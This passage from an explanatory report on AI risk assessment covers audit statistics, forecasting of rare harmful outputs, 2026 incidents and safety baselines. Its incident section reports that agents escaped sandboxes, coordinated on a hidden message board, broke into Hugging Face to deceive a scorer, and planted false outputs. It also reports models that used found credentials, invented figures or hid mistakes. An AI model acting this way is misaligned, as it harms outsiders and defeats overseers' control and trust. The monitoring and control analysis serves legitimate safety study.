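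A stronger investigator might do better, so these figures could be too low for current practice. But the test also made the task easier, since the investigator knew each model had a hidden behaviour and could guess ten times. Most guesses must have been wrong or have repeated one another. A developer who gets ten such guesses about a new model has to check them all, without knowing whether any is right.

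### Searching for abilities instead

Auditing agents look for what a model tends to do, while *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a similar search for what a model can do. One model, the "scientist", generates families of tasks and specifies which ability each family measures, such as basic string manipulation. It writes several versions of each task with different data, and the subject model attempts them. An AI judge marks the open-ended answers. The scientist then uses the results to design new tasks intended to produce interesting or surprising outcomes. The scientist and the subject can be the same model.

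This could reveal abilities that nobody had thought to test for. For example, a scientist model might find that a new model can work out who is on duty at a water plant from ten years of council minutes. But a person or another model would still have to identify why that is dangerous and write the threat model. The AI judge is also less reliable in the cases that matter most. A correct solution is often easier to recognise than to produce, but this is less true of a plan for an attack that nobody has tried.

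### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose an audit of a million conversations finds no faults. If a fault occurs at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would probably have shown up, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound. For this audit, the bound is three in a million, which still allows about 3,000 cases in a billion conversations.

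The bound also assumes that the audit detects every case in its sample. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. For the 700,000 conversations in the audit of GPT-5.4, 3/*n* is about one in 233,000, but Williams and colleagues could rule out new faults only down to a rate of one in 35,000, mainly because they did not rely on the audit to detect anything that appeared fewer than ten times. The conversations must also be independent. If a million of them follow only 10,000 basic patterns, and the fault depends on the pattern, then *n* is closer to 10,000 and a billion conversations could contain 300,000 cases. Finally, future users must behave like past ones. Attackers in particular will not, because anyone who finds a prompt that works will repeat it and share it.

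A different calculation, the Good-Turing estimate, estimates how likely the next incident is to be of a new type. I. J. Good developed it from an idea of Alan Turing's. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a company has sorted 200 incidents into types, and 12 of those types have occurred only once, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. Types seen once are a good guide because they came close to not being seen at all. If the company has 40 incidents per million conversations, it should expect two or three of a new type in the next million.

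This estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the last 200, so it is least reliable just after a new model or tool arrives, when a developer would most want it. It also depends on how people sort the incidents. If an analyst files calculator hacking under "lying about tools", a new type disappears from the count. The count also omits unreported harms. If no type has occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is not credible. Like the estimate from the marked fish, the 6% does not measure severity.

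### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers can find more harmful behaviour with the same questions by asking each one many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they made each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they made each one 10,000 times. A request that a model seems to refuse may therefore have a small but measurable chance of getting a harmful answer.

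*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses these small chances to predict failures that have not yet happened. The researchers estimate each request's chance of producing a named behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, and look at the requests with the highest chances. The highest chance tends to rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so the researchers can extend the trend beyond their sample.

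For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests succeeds once in 10,000 attempts (10⁻⁴), and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 (10⁻³). The tenfold increase in requests has shrunk the exponent to three quarters of its size. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests will succeed about once in 180 attempts (10⁻²·²⁵), and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 50. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest chances in the sample. They transform each chance *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests.

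When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, their forecasts of the most dangerous request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. That is useful because a forecast that is too low gives false comfort. But the test requests always came from the same source as the later ones, so the researchers did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt.

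In a later test, described in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real users' requests from WildChat that were marked as toxic. They tried to predict the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven open models tested. They point out that the trend may not stay straight beyond the sample, and that a sample may lack some rare, far more dangerous kind of request. If one request in 100 million makes a model comply when it should refuse, a million test requests will probably include none of them, while ten billion real ones will include about a hundred. No forecasting method can predict the effects of these rare requests if the common ones carry no information about them.

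There are two remedies, but both require testers to describe the behaviour in advance. Angell and colleagues measure rare harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by questioning a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If that version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the real model, they count each occurrence as a thousandth of one. Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures follow the forecast more closely. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer.

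They warn that a model trained this way could score better without becoming safer, for example by giving the password away later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. They checked for this by sampling 8,064 full replies from a version of the game with a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. By the 3/*n* rule, the trained model's true leak rate could still be as high as about one reply in 2,700.

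## What did the incidents of 2026 show about risks that were missed?

Workshops, red teams and automated audits aim to find dangers before they cause damage. In 2026 several models caused damage before these methods caught the problem, mostly while their developers were training or testing them. In most of these incidents the developer had already named the general danger but was not watching for it where it appeared. But OpenAI seems to have been surprised by how well large numbers of separate agents could work together, and by a safety test that turned into a real attack.

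### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI meant each agent (a copy of a model that can use tools) to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. But agents, without being told to, found ways to message one another and reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

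Hugging Face detected the break-in first and stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it disclosed its role on 21 July. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). It announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI led its security staff to some stolen credentials, which they asked Hugging Face to cancel. OpenAI learned that it was the intruder because Hugging Face had already cancelled those credentials while dealing with the break-in, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

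OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several signs that the company missed or did not act on. The table lists the main ones from OpenAI's own account.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage still did not know about the board |
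| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, signs that someone had taken full control of the service that hosted the board | Staff took the service offline, blocked the known routes and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |

By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

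An outside evaluator had also given a warning. On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made it hard to interpret METR's measurement of how long a task the model could complete. The attack on Hugging Face also began with cheating.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

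To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove that it had broken into the target. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would also check how they had got the flag. They spent days trying to deceive this check. Many joined the attack because they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check, so they could have cheated without anything from Hugging Face.

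In July OpenAI had said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to understand the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but accepts that many agents kept attacking days after they had the correct flag. Keeping the answers offline could deal with agents that are looking for them, but not with agents that already have the answer and are worried about how they got it. Those agents need an acceptable way to report that a task is broken, and OpenAI says it is now training its models to make such reports.

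The evidence on motive comes mostly from the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts, a method they admit was often unreliable. They could not question the main model. About 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs that the agents under investigation had planted while practising ways to fool the scorer, although the ones the investigators found were small and obvious. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or why the safeguards failed, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of both.

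### Break-ins, a dormant wiki and invented figures

Anthropic reported on 30 July that three Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real organisations during evaluations. The Next Web noted that the company had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic's compliance framework already covered both cyberattacks and loss of control, so this type of harm was not new to the company. But two leading developers had now harmed outsiders through safety tests, which makes it harder to treat the Hugging Face case as a one-off accident.

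In early September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described what OpenAI now calls the "wiki incident". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about twenty edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not told the public about the incident, and promised rules for reporting such cases.

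OpenAI published the rules on 16 September, along with six reports of misbehaviour during training and evaluation. In one case, a model looking for earnings figures in a California county used, without permission, an access key it had found online. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up and attributed them to a legitimate source, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. Another model had found the right list of large lakes but had no web page to cite, so it put its answer online to cite it. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes left itself instructions for hiding mistakes, and often followed them. Other agents shared files through public hosting sites.

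The six reports covered behaviour at OpenAI that the company disclosed itself, and most of it was familiar. Researchers had been documenting invention and concealment in language models for years, and the simulated deployments described earlier had graders for several forms of both. OpenAI cautioned that the reports described individual cases and did not show how common they were.

### What OpenAI had named but not watched

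OpenAI had already named much of what went wrong in July. Its 2025 framework discussed models bypassing sandboxes and monitoring, and its threat model for cyberattacks included a misaligned model acting alone. OpenAI was also treating GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity before the incident. Researchers had known for at least a decade about this kind of cheating, which they call reward hacking because the model earns its reward in an unintended way.

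In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) calls the breach a familiar failure of isolation. Security engineers have struggled with sandboxes for more than thirty years, so they now assume that an intruder will eventually get out and plan to limit the damage. OpenAI instead let every agent reach a shared service connected to the outside world. Horatau seems right about the containment, and a better-isolated test might have prevented the breach even if nobody had understood why the agents tried to get out.

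OpenAI also had suitable monitors, which read models' written reasoning and covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. The company did not run them on these evaluations because it had underestimated the research model. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so the company could run a hacking test on an unreleased model that nobody had rated Critical, with the model's normal protections off, without clearly breaking the rules.

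So the escape and the break-in are the same kind of case as the earlier example of the model that copied itself out while the logs were off. A longer list of dangers would not have helped, because the people who saw the warnings in June did not need a new category to justify stopping the test.

### What OpenAI had not named

The coordination between agents is harder to fit into the old categories. OpenAI had written about models colluding with their monitors, but these agents were helping other agents that were working on different tasks. OpenAI had not told them about one another, and helping usually brought them no reward.

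The behaviour began on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether any other agent had it, much like the notes the imaginary engineer found earlier in shared code. OpenAI believes the habit spread from training that taught models to work together through an official tool. When it later reviewed the training records, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply during one of the runs behind the research model. Under its "plausible" criterion, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can trace a causal path to severe harm. In May nobody could have traced such a path from a request for a file, and by the time the path was clear in July, the agents had already followed it.

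Working in a large group changed how the agents behaved as well as how much they did. Some risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, to gather information for the others. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% quickly joined in, even though many recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Testing a single agent would have missed this pressure from other agents, and might have made the model seem more cautious than it was in a group.

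Neither of OpenAI's lists included evaluations as a source of harm, because the company used evaluations to look for harm. To test the limits of its models' abilities, OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and given some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy. These conditions made the test thorough, but they also made it dangerous. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the message board.

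The impossible tasks then gave the agents a reason to keep looking for other routes. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI later tested how readily models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, and the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers normally use. This is reassuring about ordinary customer use, but it also means that a company can put outsiders at risk while testing a product that is reasonably safe when released.

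Security engineers would have known that a hacking test needs strong isolation, and researchers had long worried about groups of AI agents. But OpenAI had not made either concern a category in its framework, with its own threat model and test, so both were unknown risks by the definition used here.

### What changed, and what the replay can show

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every evaluation and reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as Astra. Small detectors first check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. If they find one, another model reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can then go through the whole record and alert a person. The Next Web put the extra computing at roughly 20%. OpenAI has also changed its conditions for running such tests.

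On 29 October OpenAI reported that it had replayed the July incident with the new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach, according to Business Today. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company believes its staff would have had time to stop the agents well before they could reach outside services.

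A replay, however, tests a monitor on an incident that its designers already understand. During its investigation, OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so their success on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch the next one. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the result, as the technology news site Diario TI pointed out.

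The alert in the replay would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the right test, but the test continued. OpenAI's new rule may therefore matter as much as its new detectors. It requires staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

A case from September is better evidence because it happened live. A model in training found a way onto the internet from a closed environment. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier training for 11 days. This shows that the system can catch a new escape route, though by then escape was the danger OpenAI was watching for most closely.

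OpenAI has a more modest measure for dangers it has not thought of. Diario TI reports that the company does not yet know how well its detectors catch unfamiliar misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the reviewing model. If the detectors missed a new behaviour completely, it would have to occur about 59 times for the sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). Seven hundred agents acting together would quickly pass that number, but a single agent that did something new only once would have a 95% chance of escaping review. Even if the sample included that case, the reviewing model might not flag it.

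The September disclosure rules may also help outsiders find patterns. An incident need not have caused harm or belong to a wider pattern for OpenAI to report it, according to Hürriyet Daily News, so the company can publish a strange case before it can explain it. These requirements are much looser than those for tracking a risk, and the request for a missing file in May could have met them. But OpenAI still chooses what to publish, and the outside researchers found the wiki posts themselves.

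### Are incidents the best source of new categories?

The 2026 record gives some support to the view that companies learn about new dangers mainly from incidents. OpenAI's disclosure rules now list unapproved coordination between AI systems as a kind of incident, alongside unauthorised actions and attempts to evade oversight. Discussion alone had not put it on the company's list before July. The incident also revealed details that workshop participants would have struggled to imagine, such as agents sacrificing their own tasks to get past a check that did not exist.

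Critics can answer that this learning came too late. Hugging Face could cancel the stolen credentials and repair its systems, but Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more damage.

A company also learns little from an incident if it fixes only the immediate fault. Mowshowitz, writing about another set of problems that OpenAI had disclosed, argued that trial and error can work if it reveals the underlying problem, but a company that keeps patching each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's response to the July outage fits his warning. Its staff closed the route they knew about without addressing why the agents were trying to get out or how the agents were sharing what they learned, and the agents found another route within days.

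The objection applies most strongly to waiting for actual harm. In the sixty days between the first note on the message board and the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI had at least three chances to learn from behaviour that had not yet seriously hurt anyone outside the company. Aviation also learns from near misses, and an AI developer has more of these to study if it keeps full records of its tests. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the causes of the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

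A log still contains only what somebody noticed. Break-ins are relatively easy to notice because they set off alarms and the victims have reason to complain. The hospital model's choice of suppliers and the pension funds' identical advice would not set off any alarms. If companies based their lists of risks on the incidents of 2026, they would be better prepared for agents that escape and conspire, but they might still have no category for the hospital and pension fund cases.

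## How are safety baselines set?

A company can protect people from some dangers it has not named by imposing certain conditions on every powerful model, whatever the tests find. Safety baselines include both these minimum conditions and the comparison baselines a company uses to measure how much danger its model adds. The two interact because many conditions apply only after a model crosses a threshold, and whether it has crossed can depend on the comparison baseline.

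### OpenAI's three conditions of 2023

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework set three safety baselines, all based on its four risk ratings: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI promised to tighten its security against theft before any model reached high risk in any category, because a thief could run a stolen copy without its safeguards. For example, the company might limit access to a short list of named staff or run the model only in restricted environments.

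The other two baselines limited what OpenAI could do with a model after adding safeguards. It could deploy the model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Work that made the model safer could continue in any case. If a model was rated critical before safeguards, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin tasks at that level of danger unless someone explicitly told it to.

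OpenAI illustrated the development limit with an invented case in which it acts on a forecast, before any test shows the danger. The Preparedness team finds a much better way of prompting and now forecasts that a model still in training will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. The chief executive agrees to stop developing the model until safeguards can keep the remaining risk at high or below. Staff also strengthen security against anyone who would now want to steal the model, and outside auditors check the result before training continues.

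### From a rating to a judgement

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still described the limits on deployment and development as current. Two months later, version 2 of the framework removed the low and medium ratings. OpenAI said these ratings had played no operational part in its work, even though it had defined its deployment limit in terms of "medium". Under version 2, a model that reaches High needs strong security during development. If it reaches High in cybersecurity or biology, it also needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it can be released.

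OpenAI also stopped repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards, an approach it now called flawed. A model trained to refuse questions about viruses will do badly on a virology test, but its score doesn't show how much a patient attacker could get out of it. Staff now list the plausible ways the harm could happen, choose a safeguard for each, and decide how to measure whether the safeguard works and how well it has to perform. They might record how much effort a red team needs to get past a filter, or how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered way around it. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment or ask for more tests or better safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can accept any risk that remains.

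Version 2 tests safeguards more sensibly but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise. Under the 2023 rule, they only needed to see the final rating. Two careful people could now read the same evidence and disagree about whether OpenAI had "sufficiently" minimised a risk.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI's 2023 rules would have allowed its autumn 2026 releases. OpenAI strengthened its protections before it released Astra, but it no longer produces the rating that those rules required. GPT-6 Cyber is a harder case, because OpenAI built it to find and exploit security flaws. CNA reports that it helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A model that does this for its customers could hardly have rated medium on a repeat of the tests. But the 2023 rules let OpenAI count restricting a model to trusted parties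 as a safeguard, and it released GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers.

### Why conditions tied to a category miss the rest

A danger outside the named categories never triggers these conditions. OpenAI could have released the model that advises the pension funds and continued developing it without breaking any of the three 2023 baselines. Even a stricter limit, such as deploying nothing rated above low, would have allowed its release.

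Safeguards against named risks also give some protection against unnamed ones. If OpenAI tightens security because a model is good at hacking, thieves are also less likely to get the model and use it for something nobody has thought of. But this works only if the model with the unnamed danger also crosses a threshold for a named risk.

A company can avoid this dependence by attaching the condition to an activity, such as training or internal use. By November 2026 OpenAI had adopted several such conditions, mainly because of the break-in at Hugging Face. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In the research stage OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment training alone can yet prevent harm. Alignment matters more once the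 model leaves its isolated environment.

### Training without the internet

OpenAI puts three barriers between a frontier model in training and the live internet. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and controls at the edge of the network cut off the whole cluster from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it stops the work automatically and pages the security staff.

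OpenAI also needs a dependable way to stop a job. Researchers write their own programs and change them often, so the company uses a central system called Control Room rather than relying on an off switch in each program, as Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). Each research job gets an identity number, which it sends with every request for output from a model. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if someone has cancelled that permission. The last output comes within 35 seconds of the order to stop. If Control Room fails, every job loses its permission.

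A shutdown switch works whatever the model is doing wrong, but a person or an automatic system still has to trigger it. 日本時事新聞 reports that when a model in training got online in September, staff began reviewing the alert within minutes, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. A faster switch would have saved very little of that time. The automatic stop should help more, if the detector catches the escape.

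OpenAI has not said how much the isolation cost, though its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the break-in, the company paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of job separately before letting it resume. Many had still not resumed in mid-August.

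### Monitoring and reviews

OpenAI has gradually extended its monitoring to more activities. In August it required the new monitors for training and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. By late October monitoring also covered employees' use of its coding product, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments with tools.

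The first detectors run at every token (a fragment of text). Monitoring adds roughly 20% in computing, though OpenAI cautions that this varies a good deal between jobs. The Next Web overstated the figure when it called it "a fifth of the machine", because OpenAI calculated the 20% only on the computing used to run the monitored models. If running those models took up half of a company's computing, monitoring would add 10% to the total.

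Monitors also depend less on a list of dangers than capability thresholds do. OpenAI's automated investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model might engage in such conduct in the course of causing a harm that nobody has described. Monitors would still miss a model that causes harm without misbehaving.

OpenAI reviews a model's safety at the two points where it gains new access. The first is before employees start using the model in their ordinary work, which lets it reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and has it redo recorded coding tasks to see how it tends to behave. The second is before public release, when the company runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models and reviews the alerts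 from internal use. It may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

| Condition | An unnamed danger it could stop | One that would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Training without internet access | A model that attacks outside systems for a reason nobody foresaw | Thousands of pension funds receiving the same advice after release |
| Monitoring of internal use with tools | Copies of a model working together to avoid oversight in a new way | A purchasing model that favours certain suppliers while following every rule |
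| Safety review before each stage | An odd pattern in the alerts that fits no category | A danger that appears only in a kind of work OpenAI's employees never do |

The reviews' effectiveness depends on what the reviewers ask. Raj reports that every research job running AI agents must now link to an approved safety case. Full safety cases were still a goal for OpenAI in September, so the approved document may be much simpler.

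According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will look for what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is the closest of these tasks to a search for unnamed risks. The four do not appear to have a veto, so OpenAI would still decide how to respond to any gaps they find.

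### Dangerous compared with what?

How much risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose that 4% of novices could carry out a harmful laboratory task with the tools available in 2021, 9% can with everything available today, including other companies' models, and 12% can with the new model. The increase is 8 percentage points against the 2021 baseline, but only 3 against today's.

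| Compared with | Success without the model | Success with it | Uplift | Size of trial needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 4% | 12% | 3 times | About 180 people per group |
| Today's other tools | 9% | 12% | 1.3 times | About 1,600 people per group |

Both uplifts are correct. The first measures how much technology as a whole has increased the danger since 2021, and the second measures how much would change if this company kept its model to itself. The last column gives the trial size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company that compares its model with today's tools needs about nine times as many people as one that uses the 2021 baseline, so a small trial will probably find nothing even if the effect is real.

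A comparison with current tools also lets danger build up unnoticed. Suppose each generation of models raises novices' success rate by a third over what the previous tools allowed. Every new model shows an uplift of about 1.3 times, which a company might reasonably call modest. After four generations, the success rate has risen from 4% to about 12.6%, though no single release accounts for the increase. Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date avoids this problem.

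OpenAI changed its baseline from current tools to those available in 2021. In the tests it sketched in 2023, biologists with doctorates and, separately, undergraduates would write instructions for making a biological agent, some using only a search engine and others using a search engine and GPT. Since 2025, a model has met OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the 2021 tools.

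A 2021 baseline is hard to test against because nobody can give volunteers the internet as it was then, and search engines now often answer questions with AI. People who have studied with chatbots for several years may also know more than the novices of 2021 did, even when they work without one.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses both comparisons on one scale. OpenAI puts a model in the lowest tier for weapons if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, and in the middle tier if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. If "search engines" means today's, the model in the example could fit both tiers, because it is a slight improvement on current tools and a threefold improvement on those of 2021. The middle tier should presumably apply, but OpenAI does not say so in the published summary.

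### OpenAI's own researchers in 2024

OpenAI measures AI self-improvement against how its own researchers worked in 2024. A model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One definition of Critical is that the model cuts the time needed for a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

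OpenAI's fixed 2024 baseline prevents gradual change from hiding the total speedup, because researchers in 2026 already rely on AI and would notice only the latest improvement. But the company has to estimate how long today's work would have taken without the models, which is difficult because nobody does that work without them any more. It would also have to separate the models' contribution from that of more computers and staff. The definition includes the word "sustainably", so OpenAI can confirm that a model has reached Critical by this measure only after months of very fast progress. OpenAI calls the measure a lagging indicator, and also counts a superhuman AI research scientist as Critical, which it could recognise sooner.

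### A trial with an internet-only control group

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone for a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About four people with the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five with only the internet (6.6%).

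With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. It would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of the separate tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between. Because the researchers made this estimate after the trial, it deserves less weight than the main result, which showed no significant difference.

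The control group only partly matches OpenAI's 2021 baseline. It had no language models, which makes it closer to 2021 than a group using rival chatbots would be. But it had the 2025 internet, with four more years of published protocols and instructional videos. If those helped, the trial understates the uplift relative to 2021. The trial also cannot measure how much one company's model adds to what rival models already provide, because nobody in the control group used a rival model. The models tested date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

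### Another model as the comparison

A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice can do less to assess a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model, for example by leaving out independent outside evaluators. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must know enough about how the reference model works and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick tests, create no materially different scenarios for harm, and have no known feature that is likely to increase the risk.

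Comparing a new model with a reference model that has already been assessed saves work on minor updates, where a full assessment would probably repeat the last one. But the comparison also carries over any gaps in the earlier assessment. For example, if nobody considered the bond market when they assessed the reference model, the new model will seem just as safe. Even if it is just as safe by itself, it could make a crash more likely by giving the same advice to another thousand funds.

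### If a rival has weaker safeguards

When OpenAI decides whether safeguards are good enough, its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that already exists because other companies have deployed models above the same threshold. Under a clause on marginal risk, OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information that supports this claim.

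Anthropic once had a similar clause, which allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. If Anthropic did so, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacks adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

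The main objection is that all developers could weaken their safeguards together, each citing the others. Suppose an attacker tries each of five companies' models once, and the companies' safeguards work independently.

| Share of attempts that the safeguards block | Chance that at least one model helps |
|---|---|
| 99% at all five companies | 4.9% |
| 90% at one, 99% at four | 13.5% |
| 90% at two, 99% at three | 21.4% |
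| 90% at all five | 41.0% |
| None at one, 99% at four | 100% |

The first company to weaken its safeguards adds 8.6 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, and the fifth adds 5.9. Each later company can truthfully say that it added less than the one before, but together the five raise the attacker's chance more than eightfold. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the weakest company would help very little. If the other four stopped weakening their safeguards at 91% instead of 90%, the attacker's chance would still be 38%. The more important condition is that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it does.

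In the table's last row, however, one company has no safeguards, so the attacker can simply use its model. The other four companies' strict safeguards then achieve nothing, and they inconvenience honest biologists and security researchers. OpenAI similarly warns in its framework that a rival's careless release would limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce the risk. The argument is correct for that case, but real cases are seldom so extreme. If the unprotected model is less capable, or the attacker doesn't have access to it, strict safeguards elsewhere still prevent some attacks.

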